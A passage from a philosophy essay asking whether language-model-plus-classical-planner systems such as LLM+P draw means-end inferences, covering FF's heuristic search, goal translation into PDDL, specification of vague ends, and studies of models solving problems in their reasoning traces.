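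FF finds a relaxed plan by working backwards from the goal. Satisfying A takes a delivery, which requires the robot to be at A with a paper, which in turn takes a move and a pick-up. Satisfying B takes another move and another delivery, but the same paper will do. That makes five actions, so the estimate at the start is 5. For the four states that the robot can reach next, the estimates are:

| First action | What the relaxed problem still requires | Estimate |
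|---|---|---|
| Pick up paper 1 | Two moves, two deliveries | 4 |
| Pick up paper 2 | Two moves, two deliveries | 4 |
| Move to A | A move back, a pick-up, a move to B, two deliveries | 5 |
| Move to B | A move back, a pick-up, a move to A, two deliveries | 5 |

FF commits to the first state it finds with an estimate below 5. In that state the robot has picked up a paper, so FF drops the branches on which the robot leaves empty-handed. If no state one step away has a lower estimate, FF looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. It also records the states it has visited and drops any branch that leads back to one of them.

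At the next choice, the estimate misleads FF. Picking up the second paper leaves the estimate at 4, because one paper can serve both customers in the relaxed problem. Moving to A lowers it to 3, so FF moves the robot with only one paper. The robot then has to return for the other, and the plan takes seven actions.

A solver that guarantees the shortest plan can't commit so early. One standard method adds the number of actions already taken to the estimate and always continues from the state with the lowest total. Once the robot has delivered its only paper to A, it has taken three actions and the estimate is 4, for a total of 7. When the robot is at the base with both papers, it has taken two actions and the estimate is also 4, for a total of 6. The search therefore goes back to that state and finds the six-action plan.

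LLM+P's planner, Fast Downward, can use a different kind of estimate. Helmert (2011) explains in *The Fast Downward Planning System* that it first rewrites the PDDL problem, replacing the separate true-or-false facts about whether the robot is at each location with a single variable for where it is. This makes dependencies easier to see. What the robot can do with a paper depends on where the robot is, but where it can go doesn't depend on the papers, so the planner can treat the route as a smaller problem within the larger one. Helmert argues that people often plan this way too. Someone sending a parcel to another city can decide to send it by car, then truck, then car, before choosing the roads. Fast Downward also has its own version of FF's greedy search, which Kaynar (2026) compares with the original in *Variants of Enforced Hill Climbing*.

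FF's estimate is the part of this process that most resembles Aristotle's cloak example, because FF also works backwards, from deliveries to pick-ups.

### What the guarantees cover

Liu and colleagues chose classical planners partly because most of them are sound and complete. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid for the files it received, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. FF's greedy search is sound but incomplete, because it never takes back an action. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that it always succeeds on problems without dead ends, which are states the robot can get into but can't reach the goal from. Delivery has dead ends, since a robot that gives both papers to A has none left for B. If the greedy search fails, FF starts again with a complete search.

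Completeness also assumes unlimited time and memory. No known method solves every planning problem quickly, and LLM+P's planner had a time limit. On tasks where a robot mixes cocktails, LLM+P solved 20% when the planner had to guarantee the shortest plan, and all of them when it didn't.

Soundness and completeness don't show that a planner infers. A printed table with a correct plan for every Delivery problem of up to ten papers would be sound and complete for those problems, but looking up a plan wouldn't involve working anything out. People draw inferences even though they are neither sound nor complete.

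### "Means-ends" as a name

AI researchers have described programs in these terms since the 1950s. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. Its main strategy was means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon traced to Aristotle. The program compares the present situation with the desired one, finds a difference, and looks for an operator, or action, that reduces it. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal.

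Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, explains that the core of the program dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators". Programmers added a separate part with the particulars of each type of task, such as proofs in logic or the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. These particulars included a "table of connections", which listed the operators relevant to each difference. By writing this table, people had done some of the means-end thinking in advance.

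In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted the GPS strategy for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. They described each operator by its preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes, a format that FF and PDDL inherited. Their program used these descriptions to find relevant operators. In the newspaper example, the first difference would be that A isn't satisfied. Delivering a paper would remove that difference, so its preconditions, being at A and having a paper, would become the next goals.

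The term also entered AI from philosophy. In 1988 the philosopher Michael Bratman, with David Israel and Martha Pollack, proposed a design for an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. One component, the "means-end reasoner", suggests ways to carry out what the agent already intends. Many later belief-desire-intention systems pick a suitable plan from a library that programmers have written, rather than searching for new combinations of actions.

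Researchers have used the same name for programs that search and programs that look up an answer, so we can't tell from the name whether either of them infers. Drew McDermott warned in 1976 against this kind of mistake, which Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* describes as giving parts of a program names like GOAL or UNDERSTAND without evidence that they do what the names suggest. McDermott suggested giving the part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it understands. His warning also applies to the word `:goal` in a PDDL file.

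### Changing a rule

One way to follow McDermott's advice is to change a rule so that the old means fails, and see which part's output changes. Suppose the robot can carry only one paper at a time. The expert who maintains the domain file adds one line to the preconditions of picking up:

```
(not (exists (?q - paper) (carrying ?q)))
```

The new condition requires that the robot isn't already carrying a paper, and the user's request stays the same. In LLM+P, the model doesn't see the domain file, and Liu and colleagues set it to always give its most probable answer, so it writes the same problem file as before. A model that does see the domain file, as in the video-game system of Balyo and colleagues, should write the same goal, because the two customers still want their papers.

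The solver's output does change. The old plan now fails at its second action, and a solver that guarantees the shortest plan returns seven actions instead of six:

1. (pick-up paper1 home)
2. (move home a)
3. (deliver paper1 a)
4. (move a home)
5. (pick-up paper2 home)
6. (move home b)
7. (deliver paper2 b)

FF's plan wouldn't change, because in it the robot already carries one paper at a time. To test FF, we need a rule that makes *its* plan fail. Suppose the robot can carry both papers again, but can't return to the home base once it has left. FF's greedy search picks up one paper, goes to A and gets stuck. FF then switches to its complete search, which returns the six-action plan.

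The solver's plan therefore depends on which actions lead to which results, as the file describes them. It also depends on the end, since removing B from the goal gives a plan for A alone. The solver thus meets the minimal requirement that the accounts of inference share. The goal the model writes depends on what the user wants, but not on how many papers the robot can carry. If the model also wrote the domain file, a user could tell it about the new limit in English, and its output would change too. But the model could produce that change merely by restating the limit in PDDL, without working out that the robot now needs a second trip.

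### No ends and no beliefs of its own

The test shows that outputs depend on inputs, and critics can accept this while denying that the solver infers anything. One objection is that the solver has no end. Someone who wants the papers delivered will try another route if the road is closed, and may feel disappointed if there isn't one. The solver prints a plan and stops. If the robot later drops a paper, the solver does nothing unless other software runs it again.

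A person can want something for a few seconds and act on it, so how long an end lasts can't be decisive. The goal's role in the search matters more. It affects which states the solver explores and when it stops, but it doesn't commit the solver to any action. Nilsson and Fikes made a similar distinction between operators, which their program applied to descriptions while planning, and routines, which moved the robot. A solver's plan is a sequence of operators, and it is the same whether a robot carries it out or a student checks it as homework. The solver is closer to an engineer who calculates that opening a sluice would flood the valley than to someone who decides to open it.

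Another objection is that the solver has no beliefs. If the domain file says that the robot can walk through walls, the solver plans accordingly, and on the next run it may receive a file that says the opposite. It has no evidence to check either file against. If the real robot loses the ability to carry two papers and nobody edits the file, the plan still has six actions. However, people also reason about means from premises they don't believe, as when a novelist works out how a ghost would get a letter out of a locked room. So a lack of belief rules out inferring what to do in the actual world, but not inferring what would achieve a goal if the file were true.

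### Whose newspapers?

A deeper objection is that the solver's symbols mean something only to people. Renaming everything in a PDDL file makes no difference to a classical planner, except perhaps to the order in which it considers equally good options. Names did matter to GPT-4 when Silver and colleagues asked it in 2023 to write programs for Delivery. The programs solved 90% of the test problems with the original names and 10% with labels such as "predicate1".

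The one-paper version of Delivery could, with other names, describe a ferry that takes one car at a time to two islands. The solver would run the same search. The plan is about newspapers rather than cars because an expert chose the names and a robot or a reader uses the plan accordingly, not because of anything in the solver.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A thought about a newspaper has original intentionality because it doesn't need anyone else to interpret it. The word "newspaper" on a sign has derived intentionality because people use it to stand for newspapers. Searle argued that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality, and that a computer doesn't come to understand symbols by following rules for manipulating them. On this view, the solver infers nothing, and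 people use it to infer things about newspapers as they use an abacus to do sums. Whether the computer together with everything around it could understand the symbols is a further dispute.

Formal inference is supposed to ignore content, so passing the renaming test can't by itself be evidence that the solver doesn't infer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish logical rules from other rules on this basis, because logical rules depend on the structure of thoughts and not on what they are about. Someone who concludes by modus ponens that the streets are wet follows the same rule as someone who concludes that the paper is late. Similarly, a planner would be defective if its plans changed because "newspaper" had been renamed "car".

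But a rule that ignores the content of thoughts must still apply to thoughts that have content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that the states in an inference are mental representations with both meaning and structure. The person who concludes that the streets are wet doesn't use a special rule for streets, but does have a thought about streets. The reply therefore defends the solver's procedure but doesn't answer Searle's objection to its symbols.

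Daniel Dennett argued that no intentionality is original in Searle's sense, because human thoughts also owe their meaning to something outside them, the natural selection that shaped our brains. If he is right, the solver's dependence on an expert doesn't disqualify it. Its connection to newspapers is still much weaker than a person's, because it can't perceive a newspaper or find out that a file has described one wrongly.

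### Where the accounts put the solver

Boghossian's taking condition excludes the solver, as it does any machine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a weaker reading, on which a thinker implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion if the rule is built into the thinker. To take them to support it explicitly, the thinker must be disposed to think "this, therefore that". Their example is a logician who has come to believe that modus ponens is invalid but whose mind still follows it. The logician makes the inference without endorsing it. A solver could at best be in the same position, because it cannot endorse or reject its own steps.

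Shea's distinction offers the strongest support for saying that the solver draws the inference. A planner that uses the same procedure for newspapers, cocktails and ferries is about as clear a case of non-content-specific computation as there could be. That alone doesn't make the computation an inference, but the changed-rule test also shows that the solver's procedure, unlike list-sorting, concerns what actions bring about.

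The solver seems to do what Buckner's account requires, but the account fits it badly. The solver treats the same situation differently depending on the context, since a robot at A with one paper should hand it over if A is waiting but keep it if only B is. It also handles new situations. But Buckner's lioness judges her situation by its likeness to earlier ones, while a classical planner has no earlier cases to use and works out each problem from the file. Buckner describes a lower bound on inference, so the solver could still be inferring without comparing past cases, but the account gives no positive reason to say that it is.

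The hardest case to decide is that of bare inferential transitions. A fact such as `(carrying paper1)` has parts in a definite structure, and Fast Downward's variables, which pair a thing with its current state, arguably keep enough of that structure. The formula for the next state works as a built-in rule that if a state contains an action's preconditions, the state after the action contains its effects. That rule is part of the planner and applies to every domain. The file supplies the particular claims about delivering and picking up, which serve as premises, just as "if it is raining, the streets are wet" does in modus ponens. Time and memory limits can stop a search, but the account allows such lower-level interruptions.

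Even the solver's final choice of a plan fits the practical syllogism better than a person's choice does, because a competing desire can block the syllogism in a person but not in a solver. The file has to list any drawback of an action as a cost, which the solver takes into account when it chooses the plan.

The remaining requirement is that the states be mental. Suppose someone who understood the labels carried out the same search with pencil and paper, thinking at each step "the robot has a paper and is at A, so it can deliver". On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, that person could be making an inference at every step. The solver goes through steps of the same form, but it doesn't understand the labels. Whether it is inferring depends on whether its steps can still count as thoughts.

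## Is translating a goal already part of the inference?

A solver processes labels without using their meaning, so the next candidate for performing the means-end inference is the language model, which does handle meaning. But in the simplest designs, the model's only assigned task is to translate an English request into a PDDL file. If the model performs any of the inference in these designs, it must do so during that translation.

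There is a short argument that it can't be there:

1. A means-end inference ends in a choice of means.
2. Solver input contains the end, the starting state and the rules for actions, but no choice of means.
3. So a model that writes solver input supplies the premises of a means-end inference without drawing it.

In the Delivery problem, the goal `(and (satisfied a) (satisfied b))` can be reached by eight different six-action plans and many longer ones, and the model has picked none of them. The model is like a typist who sets a chess problem for a newspaper, copying the position and the caption "White to play and mate in three". The printed problem is the same whether the typist is a strong player who sees the solution at once or doesn't know how a knight moves.

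The argument applies only to writing the solver's input. Whether a model first works out a plan in its reasoning trace is a separate question. The second premise is also much more likely to be true for some requests than for others.

### A correct file and no plan

Jiang and colleagues, who had models write programs that print problem files, also compared ordinary formalizers with direct planners. They argue for dividing the work because the planner's job grows much faster than the formalizer's. In block-stacking, a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks on a table. With n blocks there are n² + 3n + 1 possible facts, because each block may be clear, on the table or in the robot's hand, any block may be on any other, and the hand may be empty. (The formula also counts the impossible case of a block on itself.) For 30 blocks that makes 991 possible facts, of which a problem file needs at most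 61 to describe the starting state.

A planner faces far larger numbers. Counting every set of facts as a state gives 2⁹⁹¹ states for 30 blocks. Most of these are physically impossible, since a block can't be in two places at once, but 30 blocks can still form about 2 × 10³⁵ different sets of towers.

Jiang and colleagues gave three models 200 block-stacking problems with 5 to 100 blocks, and supplied the domain file. When the models planned directly, the accuracy of all three had fallen to 20% or less by 30 blocks. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solver's input instead, it scored 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, a weaker model that doesn't write a long reasoning trace, stayed above 70% on this task until 80 blocks, then dropped to 30% at 100, mostly because it added facts to the starting state or got the goals wrong.

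Jiang and colleagues then had the weaker model translate one sentence at a time into a line of PDDL, given only that sentence and the domain specification. Its score at 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%. A model that turns "block 8 is on top of block 35" into PDDL without access to the goal can't be working out how to reach it. So a model can translate a request perfectly without means-end inference when the request spells everything out.

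The solver timed out or crashed on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared the model's file with a correct one and counted a perfect match as an accurate plan, on the grounds that every problem had a solution. A formalizer could therefore get credit even when the solver had found no plan, while a direct planner got credit only for a plan that worked. Although the scores don't show that a model and a solver together can rearrange 100 blocks, they do show that a model can produce a complete set of premises when no part of the system reaches the conclusion, and the argument depends on this. However, Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

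### Do direct planners still fail?

The gap between translating and planning is not a fixed limit on language models. Block-stacking has many possible arrangements but takes comparatively little search, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build each tower from the bottom up, using at most four actions per block. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often uses this strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of their 45 block-stacking tasks, which had up to 477 blocks, while the best classical planner solved 29.

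Other recent tests had similar results. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig "goal blocks" out of separate towers and stack them in a given order. It solved about 58% of these problems and found the shortest plan for some with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that the order of digging mattered more, the model solved just as many problems but found the shortest plan half as often. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it relies on a strategy suited to the simpler version. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 deliberately complex block-stacking problems in a test set, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit.

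Gemini 3 Flash, which did very badly as a direct planner at 30 blocks in Jiang and colleagues' test, has done well elsewhere. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), it averaged 97% without a solver on four sets of planning problems, almost the same as its score with PDDL. Those problems may have been smaller. But Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested several models on problems with 50 blocks, and performance dropped sharply for all of them except Gemini 3 Flash. Its poor result at 30 blocks may therefore have had something to do with how Jiang and colleagues set up the test.

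The argument about premises still holds despite this, because it needs only some cases of translation without planning, and the sentence-by-sentence experiment provides them. A strong chess player doesn't solve a problem just by typing it out. But as models get better at planning, we can infer less from their use as translators about whether they also considered the means.

### Goals that take some working out

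Real requests seldom arrive one fact at a time. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, tested how GPT-3.5 coped with requests that leave something for the translator to find out. They divided the job into understanding the domain, inferring the intended goal and writing it in PDDL, and expressed this as a probability:

p(g | q) = ∬ p(g | z, m, q) · p(z | m, q) · p(m | q) dm dz

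Here q is the prompt, m is the information about the domain that the model extracts from the prompt, z is the model's interpretation of the goal, and g is the goal it writes. The formula sums the probability of writing g over all possible values of m and z. Xie and colleagues call the middle factor goal inference.

GPT-3.5 translated goals well when there was little to infer. It wrote a correct goal for 99% of requests that described each tower block by block, and for all the household requests that named the object and its destination. When the request was to put a key chain in the box with two books, its goal was correct 96% of the time, and with three books 74%. When it had to identify a sofa by a book inside a box inside another box, the rate was 53%. In preliminary tests it could plan almost none of these tasks, so even this older model translated far better than it planned.

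Goal inference of this kind is reasoning, but it isn't reasoning about means. To find the box with three books, the model has to count books in the starting state, but it doesn't have to consider what any action would do. In one variant, GPT-3.5 could tell which box held more books but didn't combine that fact with the request, so it failed to choose that box as the destination.

Some of the model's mistakes suggest that it did not consider means. Asked to put two oranges on the table when there were none, it added two oranges to the problem. Asked for "a sliced plate", it wrote a goal that required the plate to be sliced, even though it answered no when Xie and colleagues asked it directly whether a plate can be sliced. It would have noticed the difficulty if it had considered how to reach the goal, but it could translate the goal without doing so.

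A translator can also narrow the choice of means by accident. Suppose block A is on B, block C is on D, and the user wants two towers of equal height. If the model writes that A must be on B and C on D, the goal is already met and the plan is empty. If it writes that A must be on C and B on D, the plan needs six actions. Both goals meet the request, and PDDL can state them as alternatives, which would leave the decision to the solver. By writing only one, the model decides whether the robot does any work, perhaps without considering work at all. The model can therefore determine which means the robot uses without choosing them *as* means, and only choosing them as means is a means-end inference.

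### When the end is vague

Some requests don't yet contain an end that anyone could plan for. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French public bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without changing or stopping on the way. Someone tired of rush-hour traffic might want to build it immediately, but the description is too vague for a supplier to bid on a single part, so somebody first has to decide what Aramis is.

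Philosophers call this kind of thinking specification, and several count it as practical reasoning. Aurel Kolnai argued that people deliberate about ends as well as means. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds a similar view in Aristotle, who speaks of deliberating about what is "toward the end". Wiggins says this can mean either something that causes the end, as a drug causes pain relief, or a constituent of the end, which in itself counts as achieving the end or part of it.

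To translate "Set the table for two persons", one of the requests that Xie and colleagues used, a model has to identify the constituents of a set table. Having two plates on the table is part of what it is for the table to be set, whereas fetching them from the cupboard is a means to that end. GPT-3.5 wrote a suitable goal in all 20 trials, although the request mentioned no tableware. For "Clean up the kitchen", 90% of its goals were acceptable by a lenient standard, but only 35% were when Xie and colleagues also ruled out unnecessary conditions. It is hard to say exactly what counts as a clean kitchen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* notes that reasoning about ends in general lacks straightforward criteria of success. This is one reason followers of Hume doubt that there is any reasoning about final ends. The entry replies that people have to clarify their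 largest aims somehow, and that it is hard to see how they could do so without reasoning.

If specification is practical reasoning, a model that turns "set the table" into a list of plates and forks has done some practical reasoning, or at least the job that such reasoning does in a person. But it may not have drawn a means-end inference. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents specification as an alternative both to applying a rule deductively and to reasoning from ends to means. Specification makes the end more definite, but the means, such as how to get the plates, still have to be worked out.

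Williams (1981), following Kolnai, holds in *Internal and external reasons* that merely discovering that an action would cause an end isn't practical reasoning. One of his examples of real deliberation is a person who wants entertainment deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. By this standard, the model that decides what a set table consists of seems closer to practical reasoning than the solver that finds a route to the cupboard. But Williams also counts as practical reasoning finding the most economical way to satisfy a desire, and fitting several desires together by putting them in order. Planners do both when the file contains costs and several goals. For Williams, such choices are practical because the person's other desires control them. In a planning system, those desires are represented only by what the user or the model has put into the file.

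### When the goal in the file is already a means

The second premise still holds after specification, because the file still contains an end and no means to it. Other requests make the premise false. Suppose customer A calls and says, "I need last night's football results." The Delivery domain has no term for knowing the results, but a model could write `(satisfied a)`, because newspapers print the results and A can read them there. The user's end is that A knows the results, and a delivered newspaper is a means to that end. The solver then treats this means as the end and works out how to get the paper to A.

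This has the same form as Aristotle's example, in which the man settles on a cloak before he considers how to make one. In the football case, the model takes the early step and the solver takes the later ones. The model's conclusion is a goal, not yet an action the robot can perform, but much human means-end reasoning also stops at a subgoal, as when someone chooses the train as a means of getting to Paris before looking at a timetable.

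The test that the solver passed also applies to the model. When the robot lost the ability to carry two papers, the solver's plan changed and the model's goal stayed the same. Suppose the user adds that the paper went to press before the match ended. The model should no longer write `(satisfied a)`, even though the domain file hasn't changed. If its goals vary in this way with what it has learned about newspapers, the model meets the minimal requirement for a means-end inference. If it writes `(satisfied a)` for anything that customer A might want, it is probably just using the nearest available term.

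Designers can encourage or prevent this step. In the game-testing system of Balyo and colleagues, the prompt instructs the model to answer that a goal can't be expressed if the domain lacks a matching term, the objects are missing, or the request is too ambiguous or beyond this type of planning. The model can check these conditions without considering whether any sequence of actions would reach the goal. With an earlier prompt that lacked this list, models often wrote a goal anyway. With the list, the six models did so for only two to four of the 45 requests that had no proper translation.

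A game tester needs this strictness because the test checks whether one exact situation can arise, and substituting another would spoil it. The models did well within these limits, although more than half of the requests came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. But a home robot would be much less useful if it refused every request without an exact counterpart in its domain file. The more freedom a designer gives the model to find something achievable that serves the user's purpose, the more means-end inference its "translation" includes.

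### Supplying the beliefs about actions

When the model writes the domain file, it also supplies what each action requires and changes. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for 41 actions, many of them for a household robot. The model received a description of the robot and of one action at a time. The action's description was sometimes as brief as a remark that it lets the robot heat food in a microwave. The model started with an empty list of terms and invented new ones as needed, such as one to record that an appliance is on. Guan and colleagues went through all the actions twice, because a later action can introduce a term that also matters to an earlier one, such as a term for furniture that opens.

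The resulting files contained errors. People explained the corrections in plain English, and GPT-4 translated them into PDDL. Planners solved 48 test tasks with the corrected files. Guan and colleagues say their method splits planning into modelling how actions depend on one another and choosing a sequence of actions. They judged language models to be better at the modelling.

The first part is clearly more than restating a request. To write that a robot must be at the microwave, and the microwave door must be open, before the robot can put food inside, GPT-4 has to draw on something like knowledge of kitchens. GPT-4 thus contributes instrumental beliefs to the inference, or at least their content. But like the human expert in LLM+P, it wrote the entries before it had any particular task, so it had no end to reason from.

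If a model writes both files for a single request, it has the end and the beliefs it needs to draw the inference available together, but this doesn't show that it does. A person can know that the shop sells milk and that there is none at home, and not think of going to the shop until it has closed. The model's authorship matters more for whose beliefs the plan depends on. When GPT-4 leaves out a precondition and the robot walks into a closed door, the mistaken premise came from GPT-4, even though the solver chose the route.

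### One added sentence

Huang and colleagues tested how well models handle familiar tasks with an unusual condition added. Annotators wrote roughly one-sentence constraints for two domains, block-stacking and a search for a coin in a house. Each constraint changes the starting state, changes the goal, restricts the actions or restricts the states that may occur along the way. The models either planned directly or wrote both the domain and problem files, with only the names and parameters of the actions supplied.

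In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block next to them, and the user wants the blue block on top of the red one. This normally takes four actions. If the user adds that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately afterwards, the shortest plan grows to six actions, because the arm has to pick up the yellow block and put it back down before it can finish.

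The constraint is easy to state in English but has no direct equivalent in basic PDDL, where preconditions refer only to the current state. The model has to invent a new fact, such as `yellow-next`. Moving the red block makes it true, every action except picking up the yellow block requires it to be false, and picking up the yellow block makes it false again. The goal must also require it to be false, or a plan could end before the yellow block has moved. A formalizer that gets this right has reasoned about how one action limits the next, which is close to the reasoning a planner does.

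Across the tests, adding a constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, fell by around 30%. Formalizers had done nearly as well when nonsense words replaced the names, but adding constraints to those versions cut their scores by two thirds or more. Huang and colleagues conclude that formalizers are much less robust than the standard tests suggest. The result also suggests that formalizing is more than transcription, because copying one more sentence shouldn't be that hard.

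Constraints hurt both formalizers and direct planners, but the two made different errors, so the shared decline doesn't show that formalizers were planning. Direct planners ignored the constraint, broke the preconditions of actions or produced a plan when none existed. Formalizers made more syntax errors, and they left out or misdefined the facts that would have expressed the constraint. To define `yellow-next`, a model needs to know which sequences of actions the user has ruled out, but it doesn't have to choose which of the remaining sequences the robot should follow.

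Inventing `yellow-next` may itself be a means-end inference, since the model finds a way to write a file that excludes bad plans. But the end of that inference is a correct file, and the means is a line of PDDL. A programmer who writes route-finding software reasons about means in the same sense, without deciding which route a driver should take.

### How much is left to the solver

Whether translation includes part of the inference therefore depends on what the request and the supplied files leave for the model to add. For the newspaper robot, the cases look like this:

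| What the model has to add | Example | Its part in the means-end inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the notation | "Deliver papers to A and B" | It restates the end |
| A fact about the situation | "Deliver to the customer nearest the base" | It identifies the end, using a belief about the starting state |
| What the end consists in | "Make it up to A for last week" | It specifies the end, which is practical reasoning but comes before the choice of means |
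| What actions require and change | The model gets only the names of the three actions | It supplies the instrumental beliefs |
| Something achievable that serves the user's purpose | "A needs the football results" | It chooses a means, and the solver works out the rest |

The argument about premises holds for the first four rows but fails for the last. LLM+P's test problems mostly belong in the first row, since they describe the objects, the starting state and the goal in full. A household assistant would get requests from every row, and a single request can belong in several. If a user says "I'm having friends over tonight, sort something out", the model can't give the solver a problem until it has decided what would count as a good evening and which achievable results would contribute to it.

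How much is left for the solver to do depends on the domain file. In Delivery, after the model chooses a newspaper as the way to inform customer A, the solver must still determine when to pick it up and which customer to visit first. Suppose an engineer rewrites the domain with a single action, `send-paper`, that satisfies a customer from any starting state. Once the model has written `(satisfied a)`, the solver can only return `(send-paper a)`. The model still hasn't written an action, but its choice of goal determines what the robot will do. If the model chose that goal on the grounds that sending a paper is a good way to inform A, the solver has added very little to the inference.

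## Does the model work out the plan before it writes the solver input?

A language model may solve the problem in its reasoning trace before it writes any PDDL or code. In the newspaper example, it could work out that the robot should pick up both papers, visit A and then go to B. It would then have a plan before the solver started, even if none of that plan appeared in the solver's input.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found early signs of this. They had several models write programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles, and labelled 160 traces from two of the models by hand. Fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's traces, and fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's, were mainly about the code. In many of the others, the models tried out answers and backtracked when one failed. Amonkar and colleagues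 suggest this is probably because developers train reasoning models to solve problems rather than formalize them.

The habit also appears outside puzzles. *CALM Before the STORM* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that turns optimization problems, such as those in inventory management, into solver code. On the easier problems, most of the model's flaws came from poor use of the solver, including attempts to calculate the answer by hand.

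### A puzzle with three chairs

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examines the habit on a larger scale and illustrates its definitions with a small puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. If "left of" allows a gap, there are two solutions, Ann-Bob-Cy and Ann-Cy-Bob. A formalizer is supposed to state the two rules and leave the solver to work out who sits where.

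Text in the trace counts as solver-like behavior if it assigns, tests or rules out values of the unknowns, which here are the three people's chairs. "Neither Cy nor Bob can have chair 1, so Ann has it" is solver-like and reaches a partial answer. The answer is complete if the model goes on to put Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3. A remark that no two people can share a chair isn't solver-like, because it only helps state the problem.

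The program gets a separate label, depending on how much of the trace's answer it inherits:

| Label | What the program does | In the seating puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints the trace's answer without computing it | Prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" |
| Partly fixed | Computes an answer with some of the trace's decisions built in | Puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for the other two |
| Steered | Searches all the options, in a way chosen to return the trace's answer | Tries Ann, Bob, Cy first because the trace arrived at it |
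| Independent | Searches using only the problem's own rules | Contains the two rules and nobody's chair |

The last two checks are whether the program's output matches the answer in the trace and whether the trace's answer was correct. If the trace gives Ann, Bob, Cy, an independent program might return Ann, Cy, Bob. Both answers are right, but because they differ, the program's answer can't have been copied from the trace.

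### What 2,000 traces contained

The researchers used three models that show their full traces: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. They took 100 problems from each of four datasets. In Calendar Scheduling, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. In Meeting Planning, it has to find a route that visits as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, such as working out who owns which pet, and BlocksWorld consists of block-stacking problems with extra constraints.

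Each dataset had two formal languages, one declarative and the other Python. A declarative program specifies what counts as a solution, and a separate solver finds it. The declarative language was PDDL for block-stacking and Z3, a solver for logical and numerical constraints, for the other datasets. A Python program has to contain its own search. Two of the models wrote in both languages and DeepSeek wrote in one per dataset, for a total of 2,000 traces with their programs. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to let the program solve the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

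Another language model, Gemma 4, labelled each paragraph of the traces. A person labelled 110 of the paragraphs without seeing Gemma 4's labels, and the two agreed on 103. The percentages are approximate because nobody checked whole traces by hand, and a paragraph that mixes translating with solving counts entirely as solving.

The models often solved the problems anyway. Solver-like behavior appeared in 85% of the traces, reached a complete answer in 77% of them, and used 24% of all reasoning tokens. It used nearly three times as many tokens on the Meeting Planning problems with the most friends as on those with the fewest, so the models did more of this work on the problems where a solver should have saved them the most.

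The programs made little use of the trace. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 took something from it: 47 were hardcoded, 88 partly fixed and 28 steered. The rest ran their searches independently. When the trace contained a complete answer and an independent program also printed one, the two were identical in 88% of cases. Many of the problems, including all the logic puzzles, have only one accepted answer, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that the program copied the trace.

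Not all of this solving is means-end inference. Working out who owns the zebra produces a belief about a puzzle, not a decision about what to do. Meeting Planning and block-stacking are closer to the newspaper robot's problem because their answers are sequences of actions. Meeting Planning in Python also had the most solver-like behavior, which made up an average of 38% of the trace for the two models that used both languages. With Z3, which computes the order of the visits, the average was 18%.

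### Block-stacking in PDDL

The models did much less solving in the only combination that resembles LLM+P, where a model writes PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. Solver-like behavior appeared in 51% of these traces and took up an average of 4% of the text. DeepSeek did some solving in 84 of its 100 traces and GPT-OSS in 7, although GPT-OSS did some in 56 when it wrote Python for the same problems.

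The researchers attribute the difference to the planner taking over a search that would be hard to program. However, the PDDL prompt also gave the model a correct problem file without the extra constraint, and this may account for part of the difference. The instruction not to solve the problem in prose can't account for it, because the PDDL prompt didn't contain that instruction.

DeepSeek's traces contained a complete plan for 38 of the block-stacking problems. The researchers could compare 28 of these plans with the planner's, and 18 differed. Of the 27 plans they could check for validity, 23 were valid. So the model and the planner often found different ways to reach the same goal, and a robot connected to this system would have followed the planner's plan.

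The 85% figure comes mostly from scheduling and logic puzzles, many of them formalized in Python, so it is a poor guide to systems that use a planner.

### Copying, solving twice and only encoding

When a program only copies an answer from the model's reasoning trace, it leaves nothing for the solver to compute. In one Meeting Planning problem, GPT-OSS worked out in its trace that a traveller who left Nob Hill at 10:58 would reach the Presidio at 11:15, in time to spend two hours with a friend called Robert. The program it wrote only printed sentences describing this itinerary, so if anything performed means-end inference here, it was the model.

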